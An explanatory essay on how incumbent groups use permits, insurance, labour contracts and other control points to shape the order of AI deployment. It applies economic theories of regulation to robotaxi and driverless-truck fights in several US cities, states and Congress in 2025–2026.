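# How incumbent industries influence the order in which AI is deployed

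## What it means to shape the order of AI deployment

The groups that already earn their living from a task often have a say in when artificial intelligence (AI) is used for it. These incumbents are established firms, workforces or professions whose income a new technology could raise, lower or redirect, such as taxi drivers, doctors, insurers, banks, dockworkers, carmakers and app store owners. A few can refuse an AI system outright, and more can delay it, demand payment for it or attach conditions. These choices shape the deployment order, meaning which uses, places and safeguards come first and which come later.

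Economists have studied this kind of influence for more than half a century, mostly in older industries such as trucking, coal and banking. Some argue that established groups use the state to keep rivals out. Others argue that rules mostly do what their makers intended, and that these groups know their trade well enough for their warnings to be worth hearing. Each view fits some real cases, and much of the debate over AI is about which one fits a given group's demand.

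### From a capability to its use

A system can exist for years before the public can use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. A capability exists when some system can do a task, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. The time between stages varies widely. American factories began adopting electric power two to four decades before manufacturing saw the productivity gains, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

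The same unevenness appears within AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Part of the difference is that a coding assistant needs little more than a willing programmer, while a diagnostic system has to be accepted by regulators, hospitals, payers and doctors.

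Each of those is a control point, where an outside party can allow, refuse, price or set conditions on a use of AI. Eight kinds of control point matter most.

| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | City, state or national regulators | Allow a use, refuse it, or limit it by place, hour or number |
| Insurance | Insurers | Price the risk, attach conditions, or write an exclusion, a clause that takes a named kind of loss out of the cover |
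| Labour contract | A union and an employer | Ban a machine, cap its use, or keep a person beside it |
| Professional licence | Licensing boards, for example in medicine or law | Reserve a task for licensed people |
| Payment | Health insurers and other payers | Decide whether anyone earns money from work that AI does |
| Data access | Banks, hospitals and other holders of records | Withhold the data a system needs, or charge for it |
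| Platform access | Owners of app stores, operating systems and marketplaces | Admit an AI product, block it or take a fee |
| Start date of a safety rule | Legislators and agencies | Bring duties into force before or after products reach the public |

The holders act separately, so a single refusal can be enough to stop a use. They also answer to different people. A public agency that refuses a permit usually has to give reasons, and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court. An insurer that declines to write a policy often doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone.

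Some of the delay in deploying AI has causes other than incumbents. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two promising public-sector systems that had problems with approvals, data access, staffing and their fit with daily work, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews at 12 companies. At four of the companies, the experimental AI could do more than the company used in production. The study traces this gap to missing information and the lack of any way to qualify the AI's work. The sample is small and leans towards companies that were already interested in AI. Still, the study is a useful check on the theories below, because a system can go unused even when no rival obstructs it.

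### Three different effects

Where incumbents do press on a control point, the pressure can have three effects, and people who argue about it often run them together.

Incumbents can slow every use of a technology at once. Some driver unions have asked lawmakers for a human-presence requirement in autonomous vehicles, which means a person must be on board or in charge even when the machine does the driving. Operators would then still pay a wage for every vehicle, whether it carries passengers, freight or parcels, so the main saving would disappear in all of these uses.

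Incumbent influence can change which uses of a technology come first. Trucking is a clear example. By the early 1930s every American state regulated the size and weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for a truck serving only one. The higher limit applied to trucks that carried freight to and from the trains, and the lower limit to trucks that competed with the trains by running between stations. Trucking went ahead in both states, but first in the uses that suited the railways.

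Industry influence can also change whether safeguards arrive before or after the capability. Suppose that in January a company starts selling software that screens job applicants, and a law requiring such software to be tested for bias is due to take effect the same month. If the industry persuades legislators to delay the law by 18 months, the software still goes on sale in January, but it screens applicants for 18 months before the tests are required.

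Only the first of these effects necessarily changes the overall pace of adoption. Through the other two, a group can decide who benefits early and who bears the early risk without changing that pace.

### Why small groups get their way

Most people affected by a rule about trucks or taxis have never lobbied anyone about it, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s. A favourable rule benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to let the others do the work. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit is large enough to justify the effort and everyone can see who is shirking, but neither is true in a large group.

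The American oil import quotas of the 1960s show how much more an industry can have at stake in a policy than each consumer does. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler put the quotas' cost to consumers at $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to justify studying oil policy. He estimated that the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, which was still enough to justify a permanent lobbying office in Washington.

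Sam Peltzman, an economist who followed Stigler in this field, saw this from the inside. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he recalls serving in 1970–71 on a White House committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. The trucking companies and the Teamsters, the truckers' union, lobbied hard against it, while the railways and shippers, who stood to gain, barely lobbied. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, explained to the committee that most of the 435 members had some truckers and a Teamsters local in their district, and the reform died. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years Congress had passed every item on the committee's list. Inflation had made falling freight prices popular, and the bankrupt railways were costing the Treasury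 billions. Concentrated groups can hold a position for a long time, but they can lose it quickly when the arrangement becomes expensive for everyone else.

Stigler built a general theory on this imbalance. He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. An industry can ask the state for four things: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes (as butter producers would like for margarine), and fixed prices. He thought entry control was usually the best of these for the industry, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while entry control keeps the gains with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

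Professional licences control entry to occupations, since practising without one is a crime. Stigler noticed that licensed occupations tend to serve the general public and seldom work for business employers. A big employer would have reason to fight the licence, but a patient or client pays only a little more and does not organise. This pattern matters for AI that gives medical or legal advice, because the people who would gain from cheaper advice are scattered.

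Other writers later called the result regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators come to serve a special interest instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

Stigler's best test of his theory was a regression across 48 states that related truck weight limits to the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a railway haul and the quality of the roads. Trucks threatened railways most on short routes, so the theory predicted that states with longer hauls would allow heavier trucks. They did, with each extra 100 miles of average haul associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. The three factors explained half of the variation in limits for these trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, and road quality was statistically significant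 only for four-wheel trucks. These results are consistent with railway influence but don't rule out other explanations.

Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rule-making in the Obama administration, rejects the words "as a rule". His essay for Lancieri and colleagues lists regulations that the affected companies fought, including the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which was projected to cost more than $600 million a year. Peltzman concedes that industries mostly resist new regulation, but says they take a leading part in running it once it exists.

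The political scientist Daniel Carpenter disputes Stigler's method of inferring who wanted a policy from who gained by it. Drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, which ended up favouring the established firms among them. Carpenter also shows how an honest regulator can produce the same pattern. It knows more about older firms because they have a record, so it reasonably trusts them sooner. Incumbents then gain a real advantage without having captured the regulator. An AI regulator with ten years of data on one company and six months on another would face the same difficulty.

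Carpenter adds that capture can also weaken rules. He and David Moss describe "corrosive" capture, in which a legislature means to protect the public but an agency under industry influence waters the rule down. An incumbent that sells AI may want this kind of capture, while one that competes with AI wants the kind that makes rules stricter.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians are reluctant to help a group that openly asks for protection from competition, so such a group does better with allies who support the same rule for other reasons. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, is named after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close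 for the day. Yandle argues that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" from regulators, and that the best time to get it is when the public has a real worry that the rule appears to address.

The alliance usually shows in the details of the rule. Bootleggers had an interest in a law against selling alcohol on Sunday, but not in one against drinking it. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), gives the 1977 amendments to the American Clean Air Act as the best example. They required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the exhaust gas, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, as did producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because it gave power companies much less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.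 Yandle lists the warning signs: rules that name a technology instead of setting a performance target, stricter treatment of new plants than old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt those already operating.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has applied the idea to AI, casting sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers who want fewer competitors as the bootleggers. It concludes that private bodies, including insurers, should do more of the governing. This would solve less of the problem than it seems to, because an insurer also holds a control point and has its own income to consider. Researchers have also interviewed policy experts about capture by AI companies.

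Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists has a weakness, which he partly admits when he remarks that once one knows the theory, the pairs turn up everywhere. Almost any rule benefits someone financially, so finding a bootlegger is easy and tells us little about whether the Baptists were right about the harm.

### Raising rivals' costs

Incumbents can gain even from a rule that costs them money. In the 1980s, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out the conditions under the name "raising rivals' costs". A dominant firm gains if the market price, at its current output, rises by more than its own average cost does. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than driving a rival out by selling below cost, because the firm need not take heavy losses first.

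An invented example shows how a fixed cost can shape the order of AI deployment. Two companies sell software that reads X-rays. Each charges $10 a scan and spends $6 to process it, leaving a margin of $4. A new rule then requires every seller, whatever its size, to commission a yearly safety audit for $2 million.

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 5,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Margin at $4 a scan | $20.0 million | $1.6 million |
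| Other fixed costs | $12.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Profit before the rule | $8.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Audit | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Profit after the rule | $6.0 million | −$1.4 million |

The audit adds 40 cents to the incumbent's cost per scan and $5 to the entrant's, which is more than the entrant's margin. The entrant would need 750,000 scans a year to break even, nearly twice its current volume, so it leaves the market. If the incumbent picks up the 400,000 abandoned scans, its profit recovers to $7.6 million. With nobody left to undercut it, the incumbent can also raise its price. An increase of ten cents on each of 5.4 million scans would add $540,000, bringing its profit to $8.14 million, more than it earned before the rule.

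The result depends on the form of the charge. A levy of 40 cents a scan would cost the incumbent the same $2 million but the entrant only $160,000, leaving the entrant in business with a profit of $440,000.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the audit finds any bad readings. If it finds dangerous ones, patients may be better off even with a single seller and a higher price. Sunstein similarly argues that when firms seek rules to stop competitors from underselling them, their motive alone cannot show whether the public loses. Determining that requires weighing the rules' costs and benefits.

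*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a Conversable Economist blog post on Peltzman's work, relays two examples of regulation favouring large firms. American drug approval requires costly proof that a medicine is safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up. But politics sometimes favours small firms, which have votes and are popular with legislators. When Washington allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.

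Unions can also take part. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965, concerned an alleged agreement between large coal companies and the miners' union to impose wages and welfare payments that small mines could not afford. The Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it makes such a deal with one group of employers against another.

### When a deliberate order is good policy

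Incumbents' motives can be suspect, but they often know where the danger is. An insurer has the claims files, and a ship's pilot knows which bend in the channel is dangerous in fog. Andrei Shleifer, an economist otherwise full of praise for Stigler, points out that people like safe planes, clean water and safe food, and that early twentieth-century markets did not provide these on their own. The courts were not reliable either, because companies usually had better lawyers than the consumers they had harmed.

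A regulator who faces no threats or bribes may still believe only part of the truth because most of the information comes from one side. Sunstein calls this "epistemic capture". Incumbents have this power because of the same knowledge that makes them worth listening to. A regulator would lose access to their claims files by shutting them out, but will learn only about the risks they choose to mention if nobody else is heard.

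A planned order can also be valuable in itself. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea in 2022 under the name differential technology development. They observe that technologies interact, so the risk from one depends on what else exists when it arrives. Three kinds of technology can lower that risk. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger.

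Suppose a developer builds an AI system that finds flaws in software. If the developer gives it to the people who maintain that software three months before anyone else, they can repair many of the flaws an attacker would have found. If everyone gets it on the same day, the maintainers have to repair the flaws while attackers are already looking for them. In both cases, the same people have the same system after three months.

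This principle, like the Texas truck limits, requires somebody to decide which uses go first. The Texas test was whether a truck competed with a train, while the test for Sandbrink and co-authors is whether the order lowers the total risk. Their test is hard to apply, because regulators must guess which technologies will protect and which will harm, and many do both. Regulators must also act without much evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. When evidence is scarce, an incumbent with a confident account of the hazard is very persuasive, whether or not the account is true.

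### Four questions for judging the pressure

The theories explain why a group pushes. Whether the push makes anyone safer is a separate matter, and four questions help with it.

One way to judge pressure from an incumbent industry is to check whether it addresses a hazard that data show. Heavy trucks can damage poor roads, and a weight limit based on road conditions would address that hazard. The Texas and Louisiana limits depended instead on how many railway stations a truck served, which makes no difference to the pavement.

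Conditions on deployment differ in whether developers can end them by producing evidence. A hospital might require a surgeon to watch over a surgical robot until trials show that the robot causes fewer complications than surgeons do. Such a condition gives the maker a reason to produce the evidence. Under the scrubber rule, by contrast, a new plant had to buy the equipment even if it could prove its coal was clean.

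When deployment of an AI system is delayed, the people who would have used it keep relying on tired drivers, wait in long queues for a radiologist, or go without. Judging whether the delay is harmful requires a human benchmark, which is the accident or error rate of the people the AI would replace, measured under comparable conditions. Each month of delay adds injuries if the AI does better than this benchmark and prevents them if it does worse. Developers tend to choose benchmarks that make their systems look good, while their opponents tend not to give any.

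A regulator can ask whether the group would gain from a rule even if safety did not change. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the north-western United States to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices soared, and its profit for one quarter was 81 percent higher than a year earlier. It would have earned that money whether or not the owls survived. The owls may still have needed the forest, so such a gain does not make a rule wrong, but it does give a regulator good reason to get evidence about the hazard from someone outside the group.

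## Driver unions, taxi interests and robotaxi laws

Professional drivers have a stake in vehicle automation because the money it promises to save is their wages. The dispute is over Level 4 operation, in which a vehicle drives itself within the places and conditions its maker has set, with nobody ready to take over, and stops safely on its own if something fails. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by June 2026, according to Popa (2026) in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. It still could not offer paid rides in New York City or Washington.

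An insurer can refuse to write a policy, but a drivers' union has to persuade a city council, governor, motor vehicle department or court to block robotaxis. Where the law requires a person at the wheel, that requirement stays in place if legislators do nothing, so drivers concentrate on stopping bills that would remove it. Where the law is silent or already allows driverless cars, drivers need a new rule, which takes a majority and usually a mayor's or governor's signature. In 2026 drivers did well at stopping bills and badly at getting new rules passed.

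### Two plans withdrawn before a vote

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul included a robotaxi plan in her budget proposal. It would have let towns and cities outside New York City opt in to driverless pilots and charged each company $1 million to take part. She cut the plan in February, before legislators had formally considered it, citing objections from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". Meanwhile, two state lawmakers introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, reported that Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a person at the wheel had expired by September. At that point, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

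The opponents were labour unions, road safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation that Uber backs. In Yandle's terms, the safety advocates were the Baptists and the drivers' groups were the bootleggers. The safety advocates could point to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that had struck a child near a California school, and to the company's acknowledgement that its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, Texas. Some disability advocates took the other side. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York said human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs, which a robotaxi would not do.

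Hochul's plan left out New York City, the country's largest ride-hailing market, from the start. Popa attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the unions and the taxi lobby. Taxi owners there hold medallions, transferable permits that the city issues in limited numbers and that lose value when passengers have other ways to travel. The plan would have opened Buffalo and Albany but kept the most valuable market closed. Manhattan is also harder to drive in than Buffalo, so the city's exclusion alone doesn't prove that taxi owners were responsible for it.

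Massachusetts took a similar course more quietly. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring of 2026, after Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. The *Boston Globe* reported the meeting on 30 November, and *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised the *Globe*'s account the next day.

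The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 people who drive for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Olson's theory predicts that such a large and scattered group will lobby weakly, but a union has staff to represent its members at meetings. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the *Globe* that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". He also said that officials have trouble deciding what position to take on a technology until they know its total effect on the public.

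The Massachusetts robotaxi provision was withdrawn before it got a hearing, so neither side had to produce evidence on issues such as crashes and wages. Waymo also had no permit decision to challenge in court.

### What the lobbying money bought

New York's lobbying records allow a rough comparison of two companies that both wanted something from Governor Hochul. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*, used preliminary state data for January to June 2026. Waymo spent about $1.1 million. Uber reported $10.3 million, of which $9.1 million went to Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group it backed. The group reported spending $12.7 million. Counting the transferred money once, Uber and the group spent about $13.8 million, more than twelve times as much as Waymo. The group's political committee spent a further $11.97 million supporting Hochul's primary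 campaign.

To make car insurance cheaper, Uber asked for three changes to the law on injury claims. It got two of them, a narrower definition of "serious injury" and a bar on damages for drivers more than half at fault. Waymo got nothing. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group, which monitors state government, concluded that Uber "spent as much as it had to spend in order to win".

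The comparison between Waymo's and Uber's campaigns is weaker than it looks. Waymo may have spent much of its $1.1 million after Hochul abandoned the robotaxi plan in February. Uber's main opponent was the state trial lawyers' association, which spent $715,000 and lost. Waymo faced unions, and lobbying records don't measure the influence of their members' votes. Nearly all of the Uber-backed group's budget also went on advertising and marketing for the insurance changes, not on keeping robotaxis out.

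Waymo has since copied part of Uber's method. In September it helped launch A Better Road Forward, a campaign group that it funds and advises. The advisory board includes a former speaker of the New York City Council and Mark Schroeder, who ran the state's motor vehicle department for nearly a decade. Schroeder said all 3,000 of his employees there were union members and that he knows how to talk to them. The group campaigns on traffic safety, so this time the new entrant has public-interest advocates on its side.

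### A paid monitor in every car

The clearest recent attempt to require a human in robotaxis is in Minneapolis. Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars, so drivers had no existing ban to rely on and needed the city council to act. Four council members proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reported that the rule would take effect in October 2027. Waymo was testing fewer than ten cars in the area, all with drivers, so the rule would have constrained the company only when it wanted to remove them.

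By a rough calculation, the monitor would add about $14 to the cost of each Waymo ride, which would take up most of the fare on a short city trip. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides, spread over the roughly 4,000 driverless vehicles it had by September, come to about 18 rides per car per day. If a car runs 16 hours a day and the monitor earns $16 an hour, the monitor costs $256 a day. Adam Lane, a policy manager at Waymo, called the proposal a "de facto ban".

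The Minneapolis City Council approved the ordinance on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the following day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey described the ordinance as a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety". On 15 October the council tried to override the veto but got seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

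Although the job is called "safety monitor", supporters were open that their main reason for it was employment. In December 2025, when several council members first said they wanted to stop Waymo, they told The Minnesota Star Tribune that Waymo's cars would put thousands of mostly immigrant Uber and Lyft drivers out of work (*Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*, 2025). Ten months later they defended the ordinance on the same ground. They also raised safety and traffic, and a monitor could help with some failures, for instance by driving a stalled car out of a junction. After the vote Robin Wonsley, one of the supporters, promised new rules that would put "workers and local government in the driver's seat".

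The same week, the St Paul council took a slower approach, telling the city's planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

### The Washington, D.C. bill

Washington's city council came closer than any of the other governments to writing a full deployment order into law. Companies there may test only with an operator in the car. In December 2025 Charles Allen, the chairman of the council's transport committee, would not advance a bill to change this until the city published an overdue safety study, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). Five months later he and two colleagues introduced their own bill.

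The first version of Allen's bill, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), contained a safety test that a company with good enough data could pass. The transport department could refuse a permit only if the company was not in good standing, had not supplied the required information, or posed an "unreasonable risk", which the bill defined as a risk of injury or death greater than that of "a human driver of average competence".

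Most of the criticism was of the bill's other terms. At a hearing of about ten hours on 13 July, companies, business associations and many community groups supported the bill but criticised its fees, its limit on fleets and its ban on paid rides before 2028. Fischer and Reinstein (2026) report in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* that the opposition came mainly from unions, rideshare drivers and some advocacy organisations worried about safety and the livelihoods of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. The unions wanted the whole bill stopped, while Waymo's east coast policy head told Axios that the company wanted it passed without the 200-vehicle cap (*Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*, 2026).

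Each side gained something from Allen's revised text, dated 9 November. The table lists the main changes, which Rogers (2026) analysed the next day in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

| Term | May 2026 bill | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before a company may apply | 180 days and 250,000 miles in the District | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles in the District |
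| Fleet limit | 200 vehicles per operator, with a route to more from 2028 | 200 per operator and 800 citywide, with more only by a new law |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Drivers | A study of job effects, and retraining money | The right to organise, and retraining money |
| Privately owned self-driving cars | Makers must register their systems | Postponed; the city must complete a study by 2028 |
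| If the transport department misses its deadline | It must explain the delay in writing | The application counts as approved |

The testing requirement became shorter but stricter between the May and November texts. The May text required miles in the city's testing programme without specifying that they had to be driverless, while the November text counted only driverless miles. A company would have had to average about 830 driverless miles a day for 90 days. With ten cars, that is 83 miles per car each day, an ordinary day's work for a taxi. The requirement would therefore have shown whether the system could handle Washington's streets, and it wouldn't have kept a serious company out for long.

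The change in fees matters most to small companies because they have fewer cars over which to spread a fixed fee, as with the audit in the X-ray example. The first bill charged $6 million whatever the size of the fleet, while permit application fees for a human-driven ride-hail service were $5,500, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company with 200 cars would have paid $30,000 a car, and one with 20 cars $300,000 a car. Under the revision, they would have paid $825 and $1,500 a car, respectively.

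Four operators at their individual limits would have filled the citywide cap of 800 cars, leaving no room for a fifth. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance keep perhaps a third or more of a fleet off the road, which leaves about 530 cars working at a time. Even if each of the 800 did the work of five part-time drivers, the fleet would replace about 4,000 of the District's 35,000 gig workers. The cap would firmly limit job losses, but no company could get it raised by driving safely, since that would take a new act of the council. The May bill had a procedure for fleet growth, though the plan it required covered parking, empty trips, service to all eight wards and access for disabled riders, but not crashes.

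Giving drivers the right to organise would probably have had the longest-lasting effect. Federal labour law generally gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively, and no other city had tied that right to robotaxis. Drivers would have had a permanent organisation before the first paid driverless ride, ready to lobby the council whenever a company asked for a larger fleet. Independent contractors who repair or maintain robotaxis or their charging equipment would have had the same right, so the union could also have recruited workers who depended on the new vehicles.

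Robotaxi fleets would have come first and private self-driving cars later. There is a reasonable safety case for that sequence, because the city could order a single operator to stop at once if its cars posed an imminent threat, which is much harder to do with thousands of separate owners. The sequence would also have favoured Waymo over carmakers that hope to sell self-driving systems to households. Service for wheelchair users would have come later still. Operators had until 2032 to begin adding accessible vehicles, or until 18 months after one entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, if that was sooner.

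The act needed funding in an approved city budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. The transport department would then have had 60 days to publish applications for driverless testing and 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Rogers thought paid rides were unlikely before 2028, even if the council passed the bill immediately.

Allen's own committee voted down his revised bill two days after he unveiled it (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Unions had been pressing members to block the bill since the summer, and so had Janeese Lewis George, a council member and then the presumptive next mayor. She wrote in October that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" given the jobs that AI is likely to displace (post reproduced in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). It is unclear from the vote which objection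 was decisive. The drivers gave up the bill's cap of 800 cars, right to organise and retraining fund, but they kept robotaxi service out of the city, which shows the advantage of defending the existing law.

### Driverless trucks in California

California allowed robotaxis early but was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, in part because unions had long objected to the loss of jobs. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Because the agency ended the ban through its own rules, the Teamsters had no bill to stop in the legislature.

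The Teamsters sued California on 5 August over its self-driving truck rules. In their complaint, they call the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, and they ask the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules and to declare that it adopted them in error, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Their legal argument is narrower. The union says the DMV skipped the Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, an economic study that California agencies must prepare before they adopt a major regulation.

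In the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton accepts that the union's procedural point "may have merit". He objects that the union asks for a return to the ban instead of asking for the missing study, and that it campaigns on the danger of 80,000-pound driverless vehicles while its real concern is employment. The first objection is weaker, because courts commonly set aside a rule when the agency has skipped a required step, and the agency can then do the study and adopt the rule again. A win for the Teamsters would therefore delay the rules, perhaps until a new governor takes office. Gavin Newsom's administration wrote the rules, and his successor will have to weigh the unions against the technology industry.

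The second objection is stronger, because an economic assessment would estimate jobs lost and freight costs saved, and would provide little evidence about whether a truck is safe with no one in the cab. But the union's legal argument does fit its concern, since an economic study would reveal whether the DMV had underestimated the effect on more than 200,000 drivers.

Dalton also appeals to the union's history. The early Teamsters drove horses, and when the motor truck arrived they admitted car drivers, retrained their members and helped to write the new rules of the road. The comparison leaves out the main difference, that a motor truck still needed a driver, so a teamster who learned to drive one kept his trade. A Level 4 truck can run without a driver, so a union can organise around it only by recruiting the people who load, repair or remotely supervise it.

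### A federal rule over the cities

Companies that keep losing in city halls have reason to seek a decision from Congress instead. The SELF DRIVE Act would preempt, or override, the rules of lower levels of government. It would also let manufacturers build vehicles without steering wheels or other manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a trade group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the bill against union resistance. Established carmakers therefore appear here as incumbents that want faster deployment, provided one national standard governs it.

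The bill would replace local permission with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Sidley lawyer Adam Raviv's analysis of the January draft, cited in Smart Cities Dive (2026), a manufacturer would certify its own safety case and submit it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. States and cities could not then regulate an automated vehicle with a safety case on file, although rules that apply to vehicles already in use might survive. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. If he is right, a manufacturer could avoid a city's testing requirement by writing a safety case that no official had to examine.

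On 10 February 2026 a panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-written it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a law with support from both parties. Opponents objected to preemption and thin data reporting. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also said the bill needed more time and pointed to the surface transportation bill due by 30 September as the deadline. Dingell and her Republican partner, Bob Latta, had proposed similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, but none became law. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that in August 2026 states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks, with no federal rules in place.

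Drivers would lose some but not all of their influence over robotaxi laws if Congress took over the decision. In Minneapolis, a few thousand drivers can affect a council member's re-election, while few members of Congress depend on them. But Peltzman's account of a trucking reform that failed because nearly every district had a Teamsters local suggests that truck drivers, at least, would also have influence in Congress.

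### Hazards a company can fix

Some demands on robotaxi companies respond to a failure that people saw happen. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and Waymo cars blocked streets until the company suspended its service. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the incident in Congress when she asked for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on first responders. Crash counts don't include this problem, because a stopped car can delay a fire engine without hitting anything. The unions could therefore be partly right that robotaxis handle severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic badly, even though an insurance industry study in July found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

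Allen's May bill would have addressed this by requiring each company to submit a plan for power cuts, network failures and extreme weather. A second plan would have told fire crews and police how to reach the company's staff while a car was operating, how to tow it safely and how to see whether it was driving itself. It would also have covered motorcades and demonstrations separately. A company can write these plans, rehearse them with a fire department and show that they work, and the demand ends once the hazard is gone.

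A limit on how many cars one remote operator may supervise is harder to classify. The November revision would have let the city set such ratios, cap operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. A strict ratio creates jobs, which unions like. It also addresses a weakness, since a blackout can stop many cars at once and the number of people available to help may limit how quickly the streets clear. The test would be whether the city based the ratio on records of how long stopped cars wait for help, and relaxed it as waits got shorter.

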